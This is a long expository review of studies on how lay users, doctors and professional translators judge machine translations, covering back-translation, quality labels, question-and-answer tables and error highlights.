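The pilot measured trust but not what people did with a translation. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, researchers at the University of Maryland gave visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., a task in which they had to act on the translations. The results cover the 452 of 517 participants who finished the task on their own. By their own account, 63 of them knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well.

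Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, visitors saw a short Spanish message about a place she had been, along with an English translation, and said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the message and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. After each round, they learned whether they had picked the right picture.

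The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and those in the second and third contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds:

- Fluency errors that didn't affect the choice. For example, a message about looking at children's books (*libros*) became "I looked at the children's bros in the library room".
- Adequacy errors that didn't affect the choice, because the wrong translation still pointed to the right picture.
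- Adequacy errors that did affect the choice, because the wrong translation pointed to the wrong picture.

The last two groups sometimes saw the same mistranslation. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens," but the English was "There were several girls in glasses." In the harmless version, the right picture showed a globe of screens displaying women in glasses, so a visitor who believed the English would still choose correctly. In the harmful version, the right picture showed several framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.

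| Knowledge of Spanish | Noticed fluency errors? | Noticed adequacy errors? | Chose the right picture less often after a harmful error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (63 people) | No | No | Yes |
| Some (353) | Yes | No | Yes |
| High (36) | Yes | Yes | No |

People with some Spanish, who made up most of the sample, noticed that "bros" was wrong but not that "girls in glasses" was. This fits the fluency explanation well. A little Spanish evidently wasn't enough to protect them, which matters for hospitals and police forces, where someone with a bit of school Spanish may well be asked to check a translation.

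The results for people with no Spanish are harder to explain. These participants should have been able to spot the fluency errors from the English alone, as native English speakers had done when the researchers tested the materials, but their ratings showed no sign that they did. Perhaps people who see a language they don't know stop expecting to be able to judge the translation at all. Or the group may have been too small to reveal an effect. Its 63 people were divided among three kinds of error, so only about 20 would have seen each kind, and a "no" in the table means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The same caution applies to the 36 fluent Spanish speakers, whose choices were not measurably worse.

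The harmful errors had a large effect on decisions. Their coefficient in the researchers' statistical model was −2.18, so the odds of choosing the right picture were about a ninth of those with a correct translation. A visitor who would otherwise be right nine times out of ten would be right about half the time. This is only a rough guide, because the effect depended on how much Spanish people knew.

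However, their confidence did not change with the type of error. People who knew more Spanish were somewhat more confident in general, but the researchers found no sign that visitors felt less sure when the translation was misleading. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a doctor's doubt to identify which translations need a second look.

At the end, visitors rated how willing they were to use the tool again, on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after adequacy errors that led to wrong choices, and 3.00 after adequacy errors that didn't. Both lower averages differed significantly from the third. The researchers conclude that experiencing an error's effects was enough to make people reconsider using the tool, which is relevant to whether people can learn a system's weaknesses. But the largest gap is 0.19 of a point, slightly less than the standard error of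 each average, so I wouldn't rely much on this result.

### No way to check, or no wish to?

The researchers think visitors without good Spanish relied on the translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were sure the translations were right. The usual alternative explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. On that account, people could check but don't because they assume the machine is right, so they should be confident even when they have no reason to be.

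Unchanged confidence doesn't prove that the visitors trusted the machine blindly. Blind trust would make people equally confident in right and wrong translations, but so would guessing every time. The visitors also rated their confidence in the picture they chose, not in the translation. Unlike a doctor, who can hold a translation back, they had to choose a picture and couldn't ask the woman what she meant. The experiment therefore can't show that people would have relied on the English if they had been free not to.

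Visitors' answers about how they had judged the translations provide better evidence. Those who had seen harmful errors were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English. This suggests they had begun to doubt the English and tried to check it, which people with automation bias would be less inclined to do. But their Spanish wasn't good enough for the comparison to help them choose.

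Most earlier research on automation studied people who depended less on the machine than users of translation software do. Martindale and Carpuat describe a 2003 experiment in which participants planned routes by hand or let a system do it, and bet credits on how good each route would be. Other things being equal, people preferred to plan for themselves, and they trusted the system less when it made more errors. They could do the task without the machine. Someone who needs a page of Chinese translated usually can't do it themselves, and translation software does little to help them judge the result. Liebling, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, note that popular translation tools give users few if any signs of uncertainty or quality. The tools list a language only as supported or not, although quality can differ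 even between the two directions of one language pair.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is automation bias, people need to slow down and doubt more. Designers can add warnings or cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make users think before they accept an answer. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) argues that lay users need an appropriate level of distrust, and cites earlier work in which people disliked having possibly flawed translations hidden from them and preferred warnings and guidance. But if people have no means of checking, more doubt won't help them tell good translations from bad. They need a way to assess the text, such as a back-translation or questions about its content. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* suggests trying both kinds of remedy.

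I think the lack of means explains more of the museum result, but two other studies suggest it isn't the full explanation. In the first, from 2025, Martindale and Carpuat tested 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency who regularly used machine translation to sort foreign texts but knew little or no Persian. The analysts read translated comments on Iranian news sites and decided whether each was relevant to a given topic. Their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, as the odds of a correct decision were about 3.2 times as high when they were more confident.

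So people who can't read the source can sometimes tell when their judgments are reliable. Unlike the museum visitors, the analysts had at least three months' experience of this sort of work and could see each comment in its conversation instead of a single sentence on its own. They also had an easier question to answer, since a reader can often tell that a comment is about Hezbollah without understanding all of it, whereas a doctor has to know whether every instruction on the page is right. In the analysts' normal work, a human translator also checks anything they mark as relevant before it goes into a report.

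In the other study, people could check the translation against the original themselves. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, an English text next to what was supposedly the same text after translation into Chinese and back. In fact, the researchers had prepared two versions of the output in advance. One was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that was easy to read but dropped some of the content. In the other, a researcher had put much of the lost content back. Participants rated the translation's quality compared with the original, from 1 to 7.

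With simple stories, people preferred the more faithful version, by 5.85 to 5.27. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the scores were nearly equal, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though the paraphrase had lost far more of the original's content than it had with the stories. Both texts were in the participants' own language and on the same screen. One explanation Mao and colleagues consider is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in a text. Psychologists have found that people judge easier text as more credible and of higher quality, whatever its content. Comparing a difficult original with its translation takes effort, so people may instead judge the translation by how easily it reads.

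The result may have other explanations. The participants gave a single overall rating, and some may have noticed the missing content but preferred a more readable translation of Marcus Aurelius anyway. The researchers also collected data on the two versions at different times, without randomly assigning people to one, and used only two texts at each level of difficulty. But the result resembles the one from 2018, when people saw a correct human translation and kept trusting the wrong one.

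### How far the museum result carries

The museum task was a game with nothing at stake. Doctors and police officers have more reason to be careful and might notice errors that the museum visitors missed. On the other hand, people who volunteer for a study at a language museum are probably more interested in translation than most. The researchers think such visitors may examine translations more closely than typical users do, in which case typical users would miss even more errors.

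The researchers also had to create the errors themselves, because they needed short sentences that matched places in the museum. They got some by sampling translations from language models and others by altering the Spanish, for instance with misspellings, until the translation went wrong. A current system given clean Spanish would be unlikely to write "bros" for "books", but it could plausibly translate *Vi una historia cobrar vida* ("I saw a story come to life") as "I saw history come to life", another of the museum's harmful errors. The adequacy errors are therefore the more realistic ones, and only the fluent Spanish speakers noticed them.

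## Which aids help someone who cannot read the translation decide whether to use it?

A doctor who cannot read Chinese needs evidence they can understand to judge a Chinese translation. The usual source is back-translation, which many apps offer with a single click.

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of back-translation in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*. They studied people booking a hotel room by writing messages in English for readers of Czech or Estonian, languages the writers didn't know. The aids were back-translation, quality estimation and paraphrases of the writers' English. They found that back-translation raised the writers' confidence but did not improve the final translations.

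An aid that only makes people more confident pushes them towards over-trust. Deng and colleagues connect the result with findings on other kinds of AI, where extra information about a system's output can raise trust just by being there, even if it suggests the output is wrong.

But these writers had a harder job than a doctor deciding whether to use a translated discharge sheet. They had to notice a problem and then reword their English so that the software would translate it better. Someone could see from a back-translation that a message had gone wrong and still not know which words to change. So the experiment doesn't settle whether back-translation helps with the simpler decision of whether to use a translation.

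### Labels and back-translations for 65 doctors

Mehandru and colleagues tested that decision directly with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese, randomly assigning 35 to see back-translations and 30 to see verbal quality labels. Each doctor first judged 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translation and no aid. For each sentence, they said whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and how confident they were. They then judged the same sentences again with their aid. The researchers asked them to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions in person, so the sheet would serve as a written reminder.

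The labels came from COMET-QE, a quality-estimation program that scores each translation between −1 and 1. Because a number alone would mean little to a doctor, the researchers converted the scores into three labels. They had a bilingual physician judge whether each of 125 translated sentences from simulated consultations was accurate and whether an error in it could do harm. They then used those judgments to choose the two cut-off scores that separate the labels. The table compares the labels with what the three bilingual physicians thought of the 28 translations in the experiment.

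| Label the doctors saw (shortened) | Score | Translations | Adequate | Moderate or greater clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning is consistent with the source | above 0.101 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 0.072 to 0.101 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Preserves only some of the meaning | below 0.072 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A doctor who gave out only the translations with the top label would have been right about 19 of the 28 (68%) and let through two of the nine risky ones. If the doctor had also accepted the middle label, "most of the meaning", they would have been right about 17 (61%) and let through seven of the nine. Five of the nine risky translations fell under the middle label, although it covers only 0.029 of a scale with a range of 2.

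The labels still helped overall. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the group with labels, which was a statistically significant gain. In the group with back-translations it hardly moved, from 7.9 to 8.6. (These figures seem to be percentages, so 100 would mean always right and always fully confident. Even the doctors with labels were a long way off.)

The doctors with back-translations did much better than those with labels when a translation was dangerous. One instruction told the patient to start two antibiotics, with a different dose and schedule for each, and its translation carried a high clinical risk. Of the doctors with back-translations, 94% correctly withheld that translation, compared with 53% of those with labels. The figures were 91% and 37% for a sentence telling the patient that surgeons had drained their knee, and 89% and 40% for advice to drink fluids.

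The wording of the labels probably explains some of this gap. Only two of the 28 translations were rated highly risky, the ones about antibiotics and the knee, and both had the middle label. Its phrase "most of the meaning" is a poor guide to a drug instruction, because the missing part may be the dose. Doctors with labels did far better on a life-threatening translation about epilepsy medicine, which had the bottom label, and 80% of them withheld it. A human translation of the garbled Chinese back into English begins "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure" and ends with a drug called "Clonazepam-am-bridge", where the doctor had meant a week of clonazepam as a bridge between treatments.

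### Better at spotting errors, or just warier?

The 94% alone is little evidence of how well back-translation works, because a doctor who refused all 28 translations would have stopped every dangerous one but been right only 46% of the time. The doctors with back-translations scored worse than the other group on the adequate translations. Their overall score barely changed, so any gains on the bad translations must have been largely offset by losses on the good ones.

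Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two aids complement each other: labels help doctors accept good translations, and back-translation helps them catch critical errors. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if back-translation had simply made doctors more likely to reject any translation. In signal detection terms, it might have changed their criterion without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good translations from bad ones.

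The choice of sentences makes wariness look less harmful than it is. The researchers deliberately picked complex sentences and words with several meanings, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. In a broader sample of discharge instructions, Khoong and colleagues had found that 19% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese were wrong. At that lower error rate, people who refuse too often would reject more good translations.

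All the doctors also judged the sentences without an aid first, then judged the same sentences with one. They might have decided better the second time just because they had already thought about each sentence. However, the group with back-translations also saw each sentence twice and didn't improve, so this is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of the labels. A third group that saw the sentences twice with no aid would have made this clearer.

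Neither aid made the doctors confident about using the system in their own work. On a scale from 1 to 5, those with labels rated their confidence in using the quality-estimation software at 2.6 on average, and those with back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6. The doctors most wanted a plain statement of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine.

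### How back-translation hides errors and invents them

A back-translation has been through the software twice, and either pass can introduce an error. If the translation out of English is wrong and the translation back is faithful, the error shows up in the English. This would have worked for the Kansas trooper, whose request to search the car came back from Spanish as "Can I find the car". The translation back can also add an error to a correct translation, so that the doctor sees a mistake the patient never would.

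The example that Mehandru and colleagues showed their doctors contains oddities from both the translation into Chinese and the translation back into English. The original tells a patient "you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The backtranslation reads "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The odd phrase "vein injection" comes from the Chinese, which refers to an injection rather than to placing a line. The software introduced the present tense when translating back into English, since in the Chinese the patient has already lost consciousness. Someone who reads no Chinese can't tell which translation step produced which oddity. The quality-estimation software gave this translation its top label.

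Errors that disappear in the back-translation are more worrying. Suppose the software translated "hold the medicine" into Spanish as *sostenga la medicina*, which means to grip it. *Sostenga* is most obviously translated as "hold", so the back-translation could match the original word for word. The doctor would read it in the medical sense and feel reassured. This can happen whenever the software picks the wrong meaning of an English word and the foreign word translates back to the same English word. Back-translation can also hide an error by turning a garbled translation into the sentence the writer probably meant.

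Specialists have complained about back-translation on these grounds for years. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Harold Somers as an example, but argue that their own results are a reason not to dismiss the method entirely.

How much a doctor can infer from a suspicious back-translation also depends on how many translations are wrong. Suppose back-translation hides a fifth of real errors and makes a fifth of good translations look wrong. If 50 of 100 translations are wrong, 40 of them will look wrong, and so will 10 of the good ones, so 80% of the suspicious back-translations will reflect real errors. If only 10 of the 100 are wrong, 8 of them will look wrong, along with 18 good ones, and the figure drops to 31%. An aid that worked well in an experiment could therefore produce mostly false alarms in a hospital where few translations are wrong.

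### Questions instead of a second text

Comparing two English sentences takes attention, and a reader can skate over a changed word. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a way of breaking the comparison into questions. It works like this:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in their version) splits the English source into short facts.
2. A separate program checks each fact against the source and throws out any that the source contradicts. On average, about three facts per sentence remain.
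3. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions, usually three or four of them.
4. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from the back-translation.
5. Software compares the two answers. In the version for users, similar answers appear in orange and different ones in blue.

For the kidney medicine that Google Translate got wrong in Chinese, the table might look like this:

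| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should you do with the kidney medicine? | Hold it | Keep taking it | Blue |
| Until when? | Until you speak to your kidney doctor | Until you speak to your kidney doctor | Orange |

Ki and colleagues point out that the method resembles teach-back. But here a language model answers in place of the patient, so the table can't show whether the patient has understood.

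The comparison can also produce a single score. If *N* is the number of questions and *D* measures how similar a pair of answers is, from 0 to 1, then

AskQE score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where *n* = *N*. If *D* is 1 for identical answers and 0 for anything else, the kidney instruction scores 0.5. An average like this can bury a serious error. With ten questions and one reversed instruction, the score would be 0.9, whereas in the table the blue row would still be there to see.

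Ki and colleagues first tested the score on translations in which GPT-4o had inserted errors, and it separated serious errors from trivial ones well. When scored by how many words the answers shared, translations with a misspelling averaged 0.815, and those with a reversed or altered meaning averaged 0.496. The gap was much smaller for errors that translation systems had made. In a set of biomedical texts that professional translators had marked up, translations with no errors averaged 0.736, and those with critical errors averaged 0.688.

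The researchers also simulated decisions on the biomedical texts, using fixed rules instead of people. A rule based on the AskQE score agreed with the professionals' judgment 75.75% of the time, compared with between 60% and 69% for the other quality measures they tried. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if it had more than five mismatched answers, reached 74.19%. Each text had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule must have accepted nearly everything. If so, accepting every translation without looking at it would have matched the professionals' judgment almost as often as using the AskQE score.

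A rule that allowed only one mismatch was right 42% of the time. Evidently the answers often differ even when the translation is fine. For example, one answer might be "speak to your doctor" and the other "talk to your doctor". Someone who rejected a translation over any blue row would discard many good ones, so a person using the table has to judge which differences matter.

The table also has the weaknesses of back-translation, because half of its answers come from a back-translation. Ki and colleagues assume that a good translation system is unlikely to hide errors when it translates the text back, and that at worst it will usually add new ones, making the method too cautious. That assumption can fail, as in the imaginary *sostenga* example, where both answers would be "hold it" and the row would be orange.

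The questions themselves can miss other errors. The researchers found that the score was poor at detecting changes of intensity, such as "fever" translated as "high fever." Because the questions come only from the source, they reveal an instruction added in translation only if it changes the answer to one of them.

### Four aids compared

The people in the next experiment were better placed to use the table than a fixed rule was. In their study of COVID-19 guidance in Spanish, Ki and colleagues recruited 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each saw 20 sentences, half of them with translations that bilingual judges considered safe to share. For each sentence, participants decided without an aid whether the translation was safe to share as it was or needed a bilingual review. Straight afterwards, they decided again with one of four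 aids, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- Error highlights, which quality-estimation software placed on the Spanish words it doubted, with colours for minor, major and critical errors. If it found none, participants saw a message that the AI had detected no errors.
- A written explanation by Llama 3 70B, which the researchers had asked to assess the translation in fewer than three sentences without making the decision itself.
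- A back-translation by Google Translate.
- The question-and-answer table.

| Aid | Accuracy without, then with | CWA without, then with | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.593, 0.647 | 0.156, 0.239 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 0.634, 0.693 | 0.232, 0.353 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 0.603, 0.716 | 0.188, 0.388 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 0.659, 0.765 | 0.282, 0.488 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

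Accuracy improved significantly with every aid except the highlights. The detailed results in Ki and colleagues' appendix show gains of 11.3 percentage points for back-translation, 10.6 for the table, 5.9 for explanations and 5.4 for highlights. Ki and colleagues also report gains of 18.7% for back-translation, 16.1% for the table and 9.31% for explanations, but these are relative to the starting accuracy. Back-translation, for example, raised accuracy from 0.603 to 0.716, and that 11.3-point gain is 18.7% of 0.603. The overall average, published as 8.32%, is lower than all three relative gains because it is in percentage points and includes the highlights.

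Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more than the table did. The group with the table had higher final accuracy largely because it was already more accurate before seeing any aid. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups wasn't significant, and a hospital that can offer only back-translation has no strong reason from these results to expect much better accuracy with the table.

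The table's lead over written explanations is also less certain than it looks. Ki and colleagues report it as significant, but their standard errors match what one would get by treating all 360 decisions in a group as independent. Those decisions came from 18 people making 20 each, and someone who is careful with one sentence will probably be careful with the next. The appendix gives wider confidence intervals, which seem to allow for this. They are about 1.3 times as wide for explanations, 1.7 times for highlights and 1.9 times for the table. (The interval for back-translation repeats the table's, presumably by mistake.) On the wider intervals, the table still narrowly beats highlights but no longer clearly beats explanations.

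### What the reliance figures count

The over- and under-reliance rates measure reliance on the aid rather than on the translation. Over-reliance means dropping a correct decision, and under-reliance means sticking with an incorrect one, whether or not the aid was right. Suppose the highlighting software misses a serious error and reports that it found nothing, and a participant who had planned to share the translation does so. The participant followed the aid and made a mistake, but the study counts this as under-reliance. The high under-reliance rate for highlights may therefore be due as much to the software missing errors as to people ignoring it.

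Explanations led people to correct 69 wrong decisions, about the same as back-translation and the table, with 68 each. But explanations also led people to abandon 48 correct decisions, compared with 26 for back-translation and 28 for the table. Highlights led people to correct 52 wrong decisions and abandon 36 correct ones.

People made two kinds of error, accepting bad translations and withholding good ones. The last column is a rough estimate of sensitivity, *d′*, calculated from the rates of these errors for each group as a whole.

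| Aid | Bad translations accepted | Good translations withheld | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 49% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Highlights | 45% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Explanation | 32% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Back-translation | 38% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Question table | 31% | 15% | 1.5 |

Without an aid, people stopped about half of the bad translations, about what would be expected by chance. With the table or a back-translation, they accepted fewer bad translations and withheld fewer good ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. People given explanations stopped almost as many bad translations as those given the table, but withheld nearly twice as many good ones.

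Even with the table, people would have sent the neighbour 31% of the bad translations. Half of the sentences in this experiment were bad, far more than a typical user would see. Khoong and colleagues found that 8% of Google's translated Spanish sentences were wrong. If people using the table did as well on 100 sentences like those as they did here, they would stop five or six of the eight bad translations, but also 14 good ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does to withhold a useful text.

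### Why highlights and explanations did worse

Highlights have an obvious drawback for someone who doesn't read the language. They show which Spanish word is doubtful without showing what it means. One participant called this "useless", and the group with highlights also reported the most mental effort. (Professional translators can read the marked words, which makes highlights a different proposition for them.)

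Explanations don't have that problem because they are in English. Participants rated them as helpful as back-translations and the table, at 4.39 out of 5. One participant liked them because they "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." That makes explanations appealing but also risky, since a reader who doesn't know Spanish can't tell when the answers are wrong. Yet explanations and the location of errors were among the things the doctors had asked for.

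Ki and colleagues think back-translation and the table worked better because they leave the judgment to the user. An explanation contains a verdict on the translation, whereas the table shows two answers and users decide whether the difference matters. One participant who had the table described rechecking the phrase whenever a row was blue.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of an aid's form from the effect of the quality of its content. Llama 3 wrote the explanations and answered the questions in the table. It had to assess Spanish for the explanations, but for the table it only had to find answers in English sentences, which is easier and suits a model trained mostly on English. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and a stronger model might write explanations that mislead fewer people, though they might also be more persuasive when wrong.

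### Why did back-translation help in one study and not another?

With Spanish, back-translation improved people's decisions about good and bad translations alike. With Chinese, it left the doctors' overall score where it was. The measure can't be the reason, because CWA roughly doubled in the Spanish study, from 0.188 to 0.388, and stayed flat in the Chinese one. (It does help to explain the result from 2021, when Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of what people wrote.)

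The errors in the two studies were very different. In the Spanish study, GPT-4o altered most of a set of good translations, and six of the ten bad ones had a word or phrase with a changed meaning, such as an added "not" or a word replaced by its opposite. Such an error usually remains when the sentence is translated back into English, and it stands out because the rest of the sentence reads normally. The doctors worked with unaltered Google Translate output from hospital English, in which the wording could be strange in several places at once.

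The language pair probably matters as well. When a good Spanish translation comes back as nearly the original English, the reader has a clear sign that the translation is good. When a good Chinese translation comes back in odd English, like the patient who loses consciousness after the vein injection, doctors have a reason to refuse it. That would explain why Mehandru and colleagues saw more bad translations stopped and more good ones refused. English speakers can also check the back-translation against names, numbers and words like *pandemia* that they recognise in written Spanish, but they can recognise much less in Chinese.

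The participants and the question they were asked also differed. Doctors know what a garbled drug instruction can do and may well be more cautious than paid study volunteers. But refusing a translation was a more drastic step for the doctors, because the patient would go without it. The English speakers could choose "needs bilingual review", which sounds safe and commits nobody to anything.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. The errors and the language pair seem the most likely causes, because they affect what the reader sees. If so, the Spanish result overstates how well back-translation would work with real errors in a more distant language, and the same goes for the table.

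### Combining aids, and the reader at the other end

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimation with back-translation, which makes sense because the two fail for different reasons. Quality-estimation software analyzes the Chinese directly, so it may detect an error that doesn't appear in the back-translation. A back-translation lets the doctor catch a wrong drug or dose in a translation that the software rated too highly. Adding the question table to a back-translation would be a weaker safeguard, since an error missing from the back-translation will be missing from the table too.

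A hospital would still have to decide what to do when the aids disagree. If doctors hand over a translation only when neither aid shows a problem, they will stop more dangerous translations than if they require only one aid to show no problem, but they will also refuse more good ones.

None of this helps the patient, who has only the Chinese translation. Ki and colleagues sketch how their aids would have to change for such readers. Highlights could stay on the translation, but explanations and questions would have to be in the reader's language. One set of answers would come from the translation and the other from a back-translated text. Since both sets would come from machine output, a reader with no original to compare them with would not notice an error common to the two.

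Researchers have tried giving recipients of translated messages other aids, such as two different translations of the same text or highlights on key words. According to Deng and colleagues, laboratory studies suggest that these aids make recipients feel they understand more, without extra mental effort. The studies leave it unclear whether recipients actually understand what the sender meant.

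## Do professional translators catch more errors when software marks them?

Error highlights did little for people who couldn't read the marked words, but they might help professional translators, who can, to find errors. In an experiment reported in *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that professionals corrected 60% to 63% of planted serious errors with highlights and 44% without them. Highlights may therefore help, but translators who had them still left almost two in five of these errors in the text.

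### How translators post-edit

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation. The translator usually sees the source in one column and the machine's output in another, and edits the output where needed. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes post-editing as one of the most common uses of machine translation in the translation industry, and as more efficient than translating from scratch.

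Working conditions affect how carefully translators check. Agencies often pay by the word and expect a certain number of words a day, so a translator who reads every sentence twice earns less per hour. The Open Knowledge Association paid its Wikipedia translators by the hour to avoid this. Before the *QE4PE* experiment, one translator said that post-editing was often poorly paid and put them less in touch with the text. Another said that raising productivity to save money lowers quality.

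### Where the highlights come from

COMET-QE, the program used for the doctors' labels, gives each sentence a single score. Word-level quality estimation instead predicts which words are wrong, and an editing program can then colour them. Sarti and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The first uses XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors. Given a source sentence and its translation, the model predicts which words a person would mark and how serious each error is. Such a model is likely to do worse on languages and kinds of text unlike those in its training data.

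The second uses the translation system's own uncertainty. A translation system produces its output piece by piece and assigns each piece a probability, *p*. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the system's neural network and recalculated these probabilities, and they did this ten times. Then

Uncertainty of a word = the variance of log *p*₁, log *p*₂, …, log *p*₁₀

A word gets a low score if its probability stays near 0.9 in all ten runs, and a high score if it swings between 0.2 and 0.9. The software highlights every word that scores above a chosen threshold. This method needs no human marking, but it needs access to the translation system's internals. Because it detects uncertainty rather than errors, it could miss a mistranslation of "hold the medicine" if the system always gives the phrase its everyday meaning.

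Neither method was very accurate. The researchers had three translators correct the same texts, then tested how well each method predicted the words that at least two of them had changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the uncertainty method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, and the trained model scored 0.16 and 0.19. But the translators averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 when the researchers compared each one with the group's consensus. Professionals often disagree about what needs changing, which limits how accurate any highlight can be. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a wider comparison covering 12 translation directions, warns against judging such software by one person's marks.

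### The QE4PE experiment

The study involved 42 professional translators, 21 working from English into Italian and 21 into Dutch. Only 24 of them took part in the main comparison. Six had made the reference corrections, and another 12 judged the quality of the results.

The main texts came to about 6,800 English words. Half were abstracts of biomedical papers, full of technical terms, and half were posts from Reddit and Mastodon, full of slang. An open-source translation system, NLLB, had translated them. The researchers timed the 24 translators on a trial task, sorted them into fast, average and slow groups, and randomly assigned one from each group to each of four conditions:

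- No highlights.
- Highlights from people, on the words that at least two of the three reference translators had changed.
- Highlights from the trained model.
- Highlights from the translation system's uncertainty.

Each condition had three translators per language, so one unusual translator could shift any of the results below. The translators did not know where their highlights came from.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and speed depended much more on the individual translator than on the highlights. The kind of text also mattered. On biomedical texts, which are more relevant to hospitals, two-thirds of the translators with highlights were slower than when they later worked without them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology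 when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a Reddit post.

Highlights also changed how much the translators edited. The Italian translators edited more with highlights, changing 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% without them. The Dutch translators edited less with highlights, changing 9% to 11%, compared with 14% without them.

The table shows where those edits fell. The figures in brackets show how much of the same text the translators without highlights changed. (The figures for text outside the highlights follow from ratios that the researchers published.)

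| Source of highlights | Italian, highlighted text | Italian, other text | Dutch, highlighted text | Dutch, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translators | 37% (18%) | 8% (3%) | 26% (28%) | 6% (11%) |
| Trained model | 28% (14%) | 14% (4%) | 24% (28%) | 7% (12%) |
| System's uncertainty | 25% (11%) | 11% (4%) | 20% (22%) | 8% (12%) |

The Italian translators with highlights edited both highlighted and unhighlighted text more than their colleagues without highlights did. The Dutch translators with highlights edited the highlighted text about as much as their colleagues without highlights did, but edited the rest only a little more than half as much. They may have taken the absence of a highlight as a sign that the text was fine, which would be a form of over-trust. Or the three Dutch translators without highlights may have been heavier editors. The researchers think cultural factors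 may explain the difference between the languages, but it is hard to tell with so few translators.

### Planted errors

Before the texts were highlighted, the researchers planted 13 critical errors in the main texts by reversing meanings, swapping numbers, corrupting acronyms and replacing technical terms. In one biomedical abstract, "No significant differences were found" became a statement that there were significant differences. In another, the enzyme alkaline phosphatase became a protein kinase, a different type of enzyme.

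| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Three translators | 65% | 63% |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% |
| System's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Translators with highlights corrected about two more of the 13 errors, on average, than those without. That gain would be useful, since any of these errors could matter, but the highlights may not have caused all of it. One wrong acronym had no human highlight in either language, yet translators with human highlights corrected it 58% of the time, and those without highlights never did. Highlights elsewhere may have made people more careful, or those groups may have had better proofreaders to begin with.

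The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them in. Its highlights covered 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, and most of the highlighted text needed no change, so translators may have got used to passing over the highlights. The missing "no" was hard to spot in every condition. Only 10 of the 24 translators put it back, and those with highlights did no better than those without.

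The 100% figure probably overstates how well the uncertainty method works. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, and the translation system would probably assign unstable probabilities to words it had not produced. But it would have produced some of its own mistakes with no sign of uncertainty.

### Did the final translations improve?

Other professionals then marked the errors left in a random sample of 148 segments (roughly sentences). The table gives the average number per translator.

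| Source of highlights | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before any editing | 150 | 134 |
| None | 98 | 101 |
| Three translators | 44 | 120 |
| Trained model | 99 | 134 |
| System's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |

These totals include small faults of style and punctuation. The article's two tables disagree about which counts are for major and minor errors, so the totals are safer to compare. Italian translations edited with accurate highlights made by people had less than half as many remaining errors as those edited without highlights, but Dutch translations had more. The automatic highlights were no better than none in Italian, while in Dutch one kind did better and the other worse. The judges also scored each segment from 0 to 100. Post-editing raised these scores a great deal, but they differed little between conditions.

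Human highlights didn't work reliably better than automatic ones. They matched the translators' edits more closely, and in Italian they may have helped a lot, but translators corrected barely more of the planted errors with them. This weakens the common assumption that highlights will become useful once the software is accurate enough. In an earlier experiment with German, which Sarti and colleagues cite, highlights didn't raise productivity, and the researchers blamed poor accuracy.

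The human highlights missed 35% of the planted errors, which suggests that in those cases at most one of the three reference translators had changed the words containing the error, even though the experiment put them under no time pressure.

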